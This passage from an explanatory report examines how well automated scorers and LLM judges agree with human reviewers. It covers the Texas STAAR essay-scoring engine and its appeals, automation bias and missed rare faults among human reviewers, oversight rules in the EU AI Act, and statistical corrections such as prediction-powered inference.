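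$$\text{two people: } 2\sigma_r^2 \qquad\qquad \text{engine and a person: } \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

The engine matches the level of agreement between human scorers whenever its bias, $\sigma_b$, is no larger than a typical person's error, $\sigma_r$. The two kinds of error affect a pupil differently, because a second person might correct the first one's mistake, but rerunning the engine would repeat the same mistake.

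The other criteria can be met despite large errors on a small share of essays, because of the dilution described in the previous section. For example, an essay question might have ideas scores with a standard deviation of 2 points and a weighted kappa of 0.88, both typical of the Texas results. The average squared gap expected by chance is about 8, and the actual average is 0.96. If the engine scored 5% of the essays 3 points too low, the actual average would rise by 0.05 × 9, to 1.41, and the weighted kappa would fall to 0.82. The average score would fall by 0.15 points, or 0.075 standard deviations. Both results would comfortably meet the criteria. Across all eight essay questions, 5% would be about 160,000 essays.

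The grade 3 essay is a real example on a smaller scale. In the random sample, people gave 16% of essays the top score for conventions, and the engine gave it to 9%. The question passed because the average human and engine scores were only 0.10 standard deviations apart. After people scored the flagged essays, 12% of all scored essays had the top score, so the shortfall was smaller but still there. If the 16% is right, around 12,000 third-graders missed a top score that people would have given them.

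The agency also checked the engine separately for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White pupils, pupils from low-income families, and pupils still learning English. Results were very similar across the groups, with exact agreement between 78.1% and 78.8% on two-point short answers and weighted kappa between 0.82 and 0.89 on essays. The only failures were on one grade 10 question, where the engine's agreement was below human agreement by 5.5 points for boys and 5.8 points for English learners. With thousands of responses per group on every question, this is good evidence that the engine had no large bias against any group.

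But the comparison groups pupils by characteristics such as ethnicity, while an engine responds to features of their writing. The missing top scores in grade 3 were likely spread over every group, so they showed only slightly in the comparison. The gap for conventions was 0.15 standard deviations for White pupils, exactly at the limit, and 0.08 for Latino pupils. Perhaps more of the White pupils' essays deserved the top score, but the agency doesn't report scores by group in enough detail to tell.

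### Two readings of the appeals

Texas school districts and parents who doubt a score can ask for a person to rescore the test. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests about written answers on the spring 2024 reading tests, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, human rescoring raised more than 13,300 reading scores. Computers had given 58% of the original scores and people the other 42%.

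Critics of the engine can point out that it gave most of the scores that later went up. Its defenders can reply that people score only about a quarter of responses yet had given 42% of those scores, which would make people the less reliable scorers. To choose between the two readings, one would need the number of requests about each kind of score, which the state does not appear to have published. The answer changes completely with that number:

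| Share of the 64,489 requests that concerned machine scores | Machine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, as among all responses in 2024 | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 45% | 27% | 16% |

The first row is a natural guess if districts couldn't tell who had scored what. Even then, the higher rate for human scores wouldn't mean that people were worse at scoring, because the responses flagged for them were harder. In the 2024 results, two people disagreed on 15% of short answers in the random sample and 21% in the low-confidence sample. A rough estimate from these figures, adjusted for the mix of responses that people actually scored, is that a second person would have disagreed with about 18% of their scores. The corresponding figure for answers that only the engine scored is about 10%.

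Human scores would therefore change about 1.8 times as often on rescoring, which is also the ratio of 31% to 17% in the table. The match is partly luck, since the estimate covers short answers in 2024 and the appeals include essays from 2026. But it shows that a 42% share for people is to be expected if the engine and people are about equally reliable on the same responses. The appeals are therefore weak evidence that the engine scores worse than people, and no evidence that people score worse than the engine.

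The overall success rate of 21% is also unremarkable. In the 2024 random sample, people and the engine gave different ideas scores to 41–51% of essays, and because the averages were close, the human score must have been higher in nearly half of those cases. So around one in five essays would have gained at least a point for ideas if people had rescored them, even though the essays were chosen at random. The agency does not lower scores on review, the Longview News-Journal reported in 2025, so disagreements on appeal can only raise them.

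A Texas court ruled against a group of school districts that had sued over the tests in 2024. In its July 2025 opinion, the court said that rescoring can show whether the scoring engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. A fairer test would have several people rescore random samples of machine-scored and human-scored responses without knowing which were which, and would count the scores that fell as well as those that rose.

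### Which tests did districts send?

Districts had good reasons to choose which tests to send rather than send a random sample. A request costs $50 if the score doesn't improve and nothing if it does, so at the 2026 success rate a district pays about $190 for every score raised. School ratings also depend on how many pupils reach each performance level, so an extra point helps a rating only if it moves a pupil up a level. *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), by the San Antonio television station KSAT, describes how local districts took different approaches. Northside used a model to pick campuses and sent 60 tests from one of them, and three reached a higher level. North East sent none because it had decided that rescoring wouldn't improve its scores or ratings. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City sent 597 and had 144 raised. Scores rose on 29% of the tests it sent from grades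 3 to 8 but only 8% of its high-school English tests.

The fee probably discouraged weak claims, but less so as word spread. The success rate fell from about 29% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, and the additional 43,000 requests produced only about 7,000 more score increases, or one in six. The rate may also have fallen because, under a new rule, the state itself rescores many borderline essays, which left districts with fewer strong candidates for their own requests.

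The third-grade results are an exception, because ordinary disagreement between scorers can't easily explain them. In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted came back with higher scores. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 third-grade tests did, and nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Across all grades, Dallas submitted 5,420 tests and 35% were raised, so the rate for its other grades was about 30%. Dallas presumably chose tests in much the same way in every grade, so the gap suggests a problem specific to third-grade scoring. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* describes the Dallas tests as machine-scored. Each essay question has its own version of the engine, so a fault in one version could leave other grades unaffected. Meeting the criteria in spring 2024 doesn't show that the engine could score a new question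 accurately a year later.

*TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from the teachers' association ATPE, reports that no pupil received full credit for the grade 3 essay in 2026. People still scored about a quarter of responses that year. If they scored a similar share of these essays, they scored tens of thousands without giving full marks to any, so a hard question or a strict rubric is a likelier cause than the scoring engine.

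### What the 0.5% leaves out

According to KSAT, scores changed for under 0.5% of all written responses on the 2026 reading tests. The 13,300 raised scores amount to 0.4% of the 3.2 million tests, or about 0.14% of the responses if each pupil wrote three. Districts and parents requested rescoring for only 2% of tests, and the rest count as unchanged, so these percentages are not error rates.

These figures probably exclude the new automatic rescores. Since December 2025, people have rescored the essay free of charge whenever a pupil's total is within one point of the next performance level. The Texas Education Agency (2026) keeps this process separate from district requests, but neither Menchaca nor KSAT specifies whether the 13,300 includes its results. In Northside, people rescored 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8 under this rule. If the statewide share was similar, they rescored about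 700,000 tests, and the 13,300 could include all the resulting increases only if fewer than 2% of those tests gained a point. Rescoring normally changes a far larger share of scores, so people probably raised many more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026.

Texas also uses a third kind of review, which doesn't depend on anyone doubting a particular pupil's result. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that content experts check questions that call for a typed word, number or phrase each year, looking for reasonable answers that the scoring rules reject. The state's example is a pupil who types "ferst" when the correct answer is "first". About 27,200 students gained credit this way in 2026, twice as many as through the appeals. The scoring engine had graded none of these answers, so the total isn't evidence against it.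 But the method is well suited to correcting bias in how a particular question is scored, because once an expert accepts "ferst", the state can correct every paper with that answer, including those from schools that would never have paid for an appeal.

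## Do reviewers correct the machine or follow it?

The scorers in Texas didn't see the engine's score before giving their own. In many review systems, the reviewer sees the program's verdict first. For example, a person opens a refund chat, finds "pass" already written beside it, and confirms or changes the verdict. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated suggestion even when other information contradicts it. A reviewer may accept a wrong verdict, or may overlook a fault because the program didn't flag it. In both cases, the human label repeats the machine's error.

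### Labels that moved towards the model

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics, measured how much GPT-4's suggestions influence people who label text. The experiment involved 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers chose which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in a plain list, in a list marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

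| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that people also gave with the share of people's labels that the model also gave. A score of 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from changes in the people's labels. The score for the open model Llama 3.1 70B rose about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen the model's suggestions.

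The suggestions didn't save any time, although workers may have spent some of the extra seconds answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions made workers more confident. Labelling the list as AI-written made little difference to how many suggestions workers accepted. The workers hadn't simply stopped reading, because they failed only about 12% of the built-in comprehension checks, with no significant difference between groups.

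The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. With 20 labels to keep in mind, a suggestion could remind someone of one they had overlooked. People applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts when they worked unaided and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's list, and some of those 15 additions may be right. But labels that GPT-4 helped choose can't serve as an independent test of GPT-4.

A simple formula shows what this does to an audit. If $a$ is the agreement between judge and reviewer when the reviewer works blind, and $f$ is the share of would-be disagreements in which a reviewer who sees the verdict gives way, then

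$$\text{agreement observed} = a + (1-a)f$$

The rise from 40% to 81–87% implies an $f$ of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. If the refund judge agrees with a blind reviewer on 85% of chats, an $f$ of 0.7 would raise observed agreement to 95.5%, and an audit of 200 chats would find 9 disagreements instead of 30. An $f$ of 0.7 is probably too high for most audits. The New York labels were a matter of interpretation, and unaided workers often disagreed about them, which makes it easy to defer. Someone who knows the refund policy should be harder to sway about whether a reply follows it.

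### Experts and programmers

Medical experts correct machines, but unevenly. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study of mammogram readers, the second reader overruled 63% of the AI's false alarms when the cause was a large harmless calcium deposit (29 of 46), but only 21% when it was a harmless mass (9 of 42). A single correction rate for all false alarms would hide that difference.

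In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists made 920 reviews with AI help, 312 of them on slides with carcinoma, and missed the cancer 35 times. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 reviews. These 19 shared errors came from only six cases, and in four of the six, pathologists found the cancer when they reviewed the slides without the AI. This is decent evidence that the AI misled some of them, but it covers only five of the shared errors. Most of the other shared errors could reflect slides that were hard for everyone. The AI had low confidence in all six cases, so a warning was possible.

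People also let faults through for reasons other than deference. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective, so that it only looked fine. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. Hiding the agent's own verdict wouldn't have helped these people much, because they lacked a test that would make the fault visible.

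### Why readers miss rare faults

Reviewers who see no machine verdict can still miss faulty items when nearly every item is fine. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered images for a target such as a tool. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

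Part of it follows from sensible behaviour. Imagine that each item gives the reader an impression of how faulty it looks. For sound items the impression varies around 0, for faulty ones around 2, and in both cases the standard deviation is 1. The reader reports a fault whenever the impression exceeds a threshold $t$. If a share $p$ of items is faulty and both kinds of mistake count equally, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

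$$t = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Faulty items | Best threshold | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

When one item in ten is faulty, a reader who moves the threshold to 2.1 makes mistakes on 7% of items, compared with 16% for a reader who leaves it at 1.0. However, the reader who moves it misses more than half of the faults. The higher threshold is therefore a very poor choice for a reviewer whose whole job is to find the faults, though it suits someone who wants to be right as often as possible.

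Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report a miss rate close to the one in the middle row. Students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, knowing what proportion was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. (The close match is partly luck, since the gap of 2 in the model is arbitrary.)

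A stricter threshold is only part of the explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists two other mechanisms: people stop searching sooner, and their attention is less drawn to the features of a target they rarely see. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention. The main dissent came from Fleck and Mitroff (2007), who found that many misses were hasty responses that people could catch when allowed to correct their last answer. This seems to hold only for easy searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews later experiments in which the chance to correct an answer didn't remove the effect in harder searches.

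Training doesn't stop people from missing rare targets either. Radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancers were common. The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a grader has many kinds of rare fault, people reviewing a small sample will therefore find fewer of them than the formula for random samples implies.

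These experiments all used images, and most of the searches took seconds. A reviewer who reads a refund chat line by line can't stop after a glance, so the effect might be smaller for that task. The blood-cell work is the closest to AI evaluation because Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on people's labels. When the labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, the classifiers missed 24%, so most of the human bias passed into the models.

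### Four remedies, with mixed evidence

The obvious protection against automation bias is blind scoring, in which the reviewer gives a score before seeing the machine's. The best evidence for it comes from the unaided group in the New York experiment, whose labels showed that GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47, not 0.79. That group was also faster, so blind scoring needn't take more time. But the reviewer loses any help the machine could give, such as pointing to a line in the chat that contradicts the policy. A company could get both benefits by recording the blind score, then showing the reviewer the machine's reasons and allowing a revision. The blind score would go into the audit and the revised one to the customer. Blind scoring does not help with rare faults, however.

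The best-supported remedy for missing rare errors is to plant known errors among the items being reviewed. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, they mixed in another 50 screens that all contained a T, and after each of these they showed people where it was. People then found more of the Ts on the original screens, with hardly any false alarms. Airports do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

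Planted errors have to resemble the real ones, though. When people searched for both T and O and most of the planted letters were of one kind, they mainly got better at finding that letter. If a company plants invented policy numbers, its reviewers will get good at spotting them, but it can't count on those reviewers to notice that the judge misreads the policy in Spanish. It also can't plant examples of a fault that nobody has thought of.

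Chen and Howe found a further drawback to planting targets when they compared two arrangements with equal workloads. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, which is how a large Australian breast-screening service works. In the other, only one person searched each image, and the time saved went on planted targets that raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. With planting, people probably found more of the real targets (odds of 9 to 1) but probably also raised more false alarms (6 to 1). The evidence that they had become better at telling targets from other shapes was weak, at about 3 to 1, and there were only seven pairs of searchers. Planting seems to lower the threshold in the model above more than it sharpens the impression. For a reviewer of AI outputs that's often acceptable, because a false alarm leads to a second reading, while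 a miss leaves a wrong score in place.

Planted errors can also be used to measure how well reviewers detect errors. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors and find 7 real ones. Their detection rate is about 70%, which suggests that there were about 10 real errors in total. With only 20 planted errors, the detection rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so the total could be between 8 and 15. Real errors will usually be harder to spot than planted ones, which makes the estimate too low.

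Epping and colleagues used items with known answers in another way, in a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. One-third of the images had known answers and gave feedback, and 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Making half of the feedback images cancerous instead of 20% reduced the misses on the others, again with more false alarms. Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Averaging nine of these answers showed that the group had often noticed something but understated it: among images with an average between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters were in fact cancerous. The correction stretches and shifts the log-odds of each probability $p$:

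$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

The known answers determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With invented values of 1 and 1.5, an average of 35% becomes 71%, so the image counts as cancerous, while an average of 5% becomes 19% and the image still doesn't. In the condition with 20% cancerous feedback images, majority votes on yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Recalibrated probabilities missed about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The group-level step was essential, because individuals missed about 60% even after each person's answers were corrected separately.

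Double reading, in which two people score each item and a third adjudicates if they differ, has a weaker record on rare faults. If each reader independently misses 30% of faults, both miss 9% and only one misses another 42%. An adjudicator with the same miss rate wrongly dismisses 30% of that 42%, so the final miss rate is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.30, or about 22%. Real readers do worse because they tend to miss the same faults. Becker and colleagues describe the experiments on double reading as inconclusive. Larger groups can miss more. When the average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells, a majority vote missed a higher share, and the miss rate rose with the number of votes.

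Adjudication is more useful for finding out why competent reviewers disagree. In the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but omits the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because the citizen would apply too late. Averaging their scores would hide a gap in the rubric. In such cases, Tallam recommends fixing the rubric and rechecking earlier batches. She recommends leaving disputes about policy, such as when to offer a refund, to the institution rather than a vote among hired reviewers. This kind of diagnosis is uncommon even in research. She cites an analysis of 284 papers on long AI-written texts, in which more than half did not report whether their reviewers agreed and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

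Limits on pace have the least support. Forcing people to wait before answering can prevent hasty key presses in simple searches, but Chen and Howe and Becker and colleagues report that it does not cure the low-prevalence effect. Extra time does not guarantee attention. Reviewers still need enough time to do the work, which is more than many budgets allow. In Feng, Wang and colleagues' *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), graduate-level researchers took 7.3 minutes on average to compare two answers from models of varying ability, and 10.4 minutes when both answers came from the same model. At those speeds, 200 comparisons take about 24 to 35 hours. A quota of one comparison a minute would rule out careful reading, whatever other safeguards were in place.

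### Is a human label the right reference?

All of these remedies aim for the label a careful person would give, but careful people don't always agree. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written code changes that their own projects had already accepted. Feng and colleagues cite annotator agreement of 66% on one well-known set of answer comparisons and 63% on MT-Bench. They also tested whether a person's preference between two answers changed when the order of the answers was swapped. On complex tasks, it changed for 33% of pairs. The best LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

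Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard, and propose testing judges without it. Their method gives a judge six answers to each of 650 questions and has it compare every pair in both orders. It counts the pairs whose verdict changes with the order, and the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. The method does detect unreliable judges, but a judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a nearly perfect score, because length ranks the answers consistently whatever order they appear in. Feng and colleagues support their measure by showing that it correlates strongly with judges' results on two established benchmarks, at least one of which relies on human labels.

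In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the form that reviewers fill in. They call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating, for example because the rubric is ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. Most forms allow only one choice, so a reviewer who thinks that both "pass" and "fail" are defensible has to pick one, and the resulting label looks the same as a firm opinion.

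Forcing reviewers to choose one verdict can hide that some would accept either. In a made-up example, 100 reviewers judge a refund chat. Thirty consider only "pass" reasonable, 20 consider only "fail" reasonable, and 50 would accept either. When forced to choose, 40 of those 50 pick "fail" to be safe.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose one | 40 | 60 |
| Would accept as reasonable | 80 | 70 |

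An LLM judge that passes this chat counts as wrong because the majority label is "fail", even though more reviewers would accept a pass than a fail. If judges and people resolve such cases differently, the usual agreement rate can be higher for a judge that imitates how people choose when forced to pick one label than for a judge that gives more defensible verdicts.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models that rated whether online comments were toxic. When they selected a judge by ordinary validation, it performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for indeterminacy. They still want human ratings, but with reviewers ticking every option they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, it is equivalent to add "maybe" and tell reviewers to use it whenever both answers are defensible. Some disagreements are still mistakes, as when a reviewer overlooks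 an invented policy number, and their model separates ordinary lapses of attention from indeterminacy.

A third proposal uses disagreement among people as the standard for a judge. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask whether a judge represents a group of people at least about as well as one of its members does. At least three people score the same items. The tester leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the others' scores. Because the judge is cheaper, it may do slightly worse than the person, and this allowance is larger when it would replace expensive experts. The judge passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons, one per person, by a statistically significant margin.

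If the judge is closer to the group on 10 of 100 chats, the person left out is closer on 12, and they tie on 78, the judge is 2 points behind, with a standard error of about 4.7 points. It still clearly wins this comparison if the permitted shortfall is 15 points. Calderon and colleagues found that this kind of comparison sometimes justified replacing people with models, depending on the task and the prompt.

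The test addresses a real problem with validating judges, since developers often demand closer agreement with a panel than any single human could achieve. It doesn't protect against per-item bias. In the example, the judge could fall short entirely because it wrongly passed two of five Spanish chats, and it would still win. A judge that shares the panel's blind spots has an advantage over a dissenting human who doesn't. The test is therefore suited to deciding whether a judge can do one reviewer's share of routine scoring, provided someone also runs it on the slices that matter.

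The right reference depends on what the score is for. More careful reading will settle whether a reply quotes a real policy number, because that is a factual question. But whether the reply was kind enough may have no single answer, and in that case the score should measure the spread of human opinion.

### Oversight as a legal requirement

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they have two faults. The first is that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, partly because of automation bias. The second is that, because the policies are written as if people can, an agency can adopt a faulty or contentious algorithm and point to the overseer as the safeguard.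 The requirement then makes the system look legitimate without improving it, and reviewers can be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. The medical studies suggest that his first point is too strong as a general rule, since second readers did overrule many of the AI's false alarms. But they support his demand for evidence, because it would have been hard to predict that reviewers would correct 63% of one kind of error and 21% of another.

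Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI that evaluates learning outcomes in education, so an essay-scoring engine would normally count, but an LLM judge that a company uses to compare its own chatbots normally wouldn't. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

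Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Knowing about automation bias may not protect reviewers much. In the New York experiment, people who knew that the suggestions came from AI accepted about as many of them as people who didn't, although they were told only by a label on a list, which is much less than proper training. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. To give Green the evidence he asks for, a developer could plant several kinds of error in the overseers' normal work and publish the detection rate for each, along with the number of false alarms.

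## How can a few human labels correct an average score?

Suppose a company has careful human labels for 300 refund chats and an LLM judge's verdicts on thousands more. The human labels give an unbiased average, but 300 chats are too few to make it precise. The judge's average is more precise but biased. With prediction-powered inference, the company uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's average. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named the method in 2023, but Hofer and colleagues point out that statisticians already knew the calculation as the difference estimate.

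### Subtracting the judge's average error

In an invented example, the judge has scored 10,000 chats that nobody has read, and passed 80% of them. The company draws another 300 at random from the same stream, and both people and the judge score them.

| | Person: pass | Person: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 204 | 39 | 243 |
| Judge: fail | 12 | 45 | 57 |
| Total | 216 | 84 | 300 |

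On these 300 chats, the judge's pass rate is 81% and the human pass rate is 72%. The 9-point gap is the difference between the 13% of chats that only the judge passed and the 4% that only the person passed. If the gap is the same on the other 10,000 chats, where the judge's pass rate is 80%, the true pass rate is about 80% − 9%, or 71%.

In symbols, let $a$ be an automated score and $h$ a human one. The estimate is the automated average over the $N$ unread items plus the average of human minus automated over the $n$ labelled ones:

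$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - a_j) = 0.80 + (0.72 - 0.81) = 0.71$$

The expected value of the first term is $E[a]$, the judge's long-run average. The expected value of the second is $E[h] - E[a]$. Adding them cancels $E[a]$, however biased the judge is, and leaves $E[h]$, the average people would give if they read everything.

This correction requires the labelled chats to be a random sample of the chats that the average describes. If the company had labelled only chats that led to complaints, the second term would correct the whole average using the judge's error on those chats alone. The company can still oversample some chats if it divides each labelled difference by that chat's chance of selection, as Kim does.

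The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-a)}{n}$$

The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16, which becomes negligible after division by 10,000. The difference $h-a$ is −1 for 13% of the labelled chats, +1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.17 − 0.09², or about 0.162. The standard error is therefore √(0.16/10,000 + 0.162/300), or 0.024. With the human labels alone, it would be √(0.72 × 0.28/300), or 0.026, so adding the 10,000 automated verdicts reduces the standard error by less than a tenth.

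### How much weight should the judge get?

The same estimate can take a form that shows what the judge contributes:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar a_N - \bar a_n)$$

Here $\bar h_n$ and $\bar a_n$ are the human and automated averages on the labelled chats, and $\bar a_N$ is the automated average on the rest. The judge passed 81% of the labelled chats but only 80% of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than usual. The human average of 72% should therefore come down a little, by an amount that depends on the weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, while setting it to 1 gives the original estimate.

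PPI++, a refinement that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic published later in 2023, uses the weight that minimises the variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,a)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(a)}$$

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the ratio of covariance to variance is the human pass rate among chats the judge passed minus the human pass rate among chats it failed. People passed 84% of the chats that the judge passed (204 of 243) and 21% of those it failed (12 of 57), a difference of 63 percentage points, so one extra automated pass should count as 0.63 of a human pass. Dividing by 1.03, because the 10,000 chats are themselves a sample, gives a weight of 0.61.

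| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.4 points | not comparable, because the estimate is biased |
| 300 human labels alone | 72% | 2.6 points | 300 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 71% | 2.4 points | about 363 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 0.61 | 71.4% | 2.2 points | about 425 |

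The weight also protects against a useless judge. If the judge passed a random 80% of chats, the original estimate would have a standard error of 3.5 points, larger than if the company ignored the judge. The best weight would be zero, so the estimate would be the human average. The company has to estimate the weight from the same 300 labels, so this protection is only approximate in small samples.

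Hofer and colleagues propose a related approach for judges that give one of a few verdicts. Their "chain rule" estimates take the human pass rate within each verdict and weight it by how often the judge gives that verdict. In the example, this gives 0.80 × 84% + 0.20 × 21%, or 71.4% again. The approach also works for a judge with a third verdict, such as "unsure", that has no obvious numerical value.

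### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for LLM judges. Let $q_1$ be the share of good outputs that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of bad outputs that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate follows the formula used earlier for the lenient judges in the Singapore study:

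$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{J}, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are uninformative. The refund judge passes 94% of good chats (204 of 216) and fails 54% of bad ones (45 of 84), so $J$ is 0.48 and the corrected pass rate is 70%.

The standard error of this estimate is 4.0 points, larger than with the human labels alone. Dividing by 0.48 has the same effect as setting $\lambda$ to 1/0.48, or about 2.1, so the chance difference of one point between the two samples moves the estimate by about two points.

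The method is appealing because it can use human labels collected on other systems. If the judge's error rates are the same for every system it grades, a company can measure them once and use them to correct the scores of 20 systems. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each system.

But the rates often differ between systems. Suppose A and B are equally good, and B's mistakes are easier to spot:

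| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Good outputs that the judge passes | 95% | 95% |
| Bad outputs that the judge fails | 50% | 70% |
| Judge's pass rate | 81.5% | 75.5% |
| Pass rate corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 56.7% |

The judge gave A a false lead of 6 points, and the correction increased it to 13. The correction multiplies any mismatch in the error rates by $1/J$, so the resulting error is largest when the judge is poor, which is also when a correction is most needed.

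In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a more extreme case in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large, for example, had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen.

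| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points (true lead: 4.8) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Using shared error rates made the better model look far worse, with intervals that excluded zero. Measuring the rates separately removed this false confidence but left intervals too wide to use. PPI++ was the only method that got the direction right, though it overstated the lead about threefold. Its intervals missed the true value, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ is unbiased over repeated random samples, so this may have been an unlucky sample. The estimates probably share many labelled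 questions, so the misses are not independent evidence against the method.

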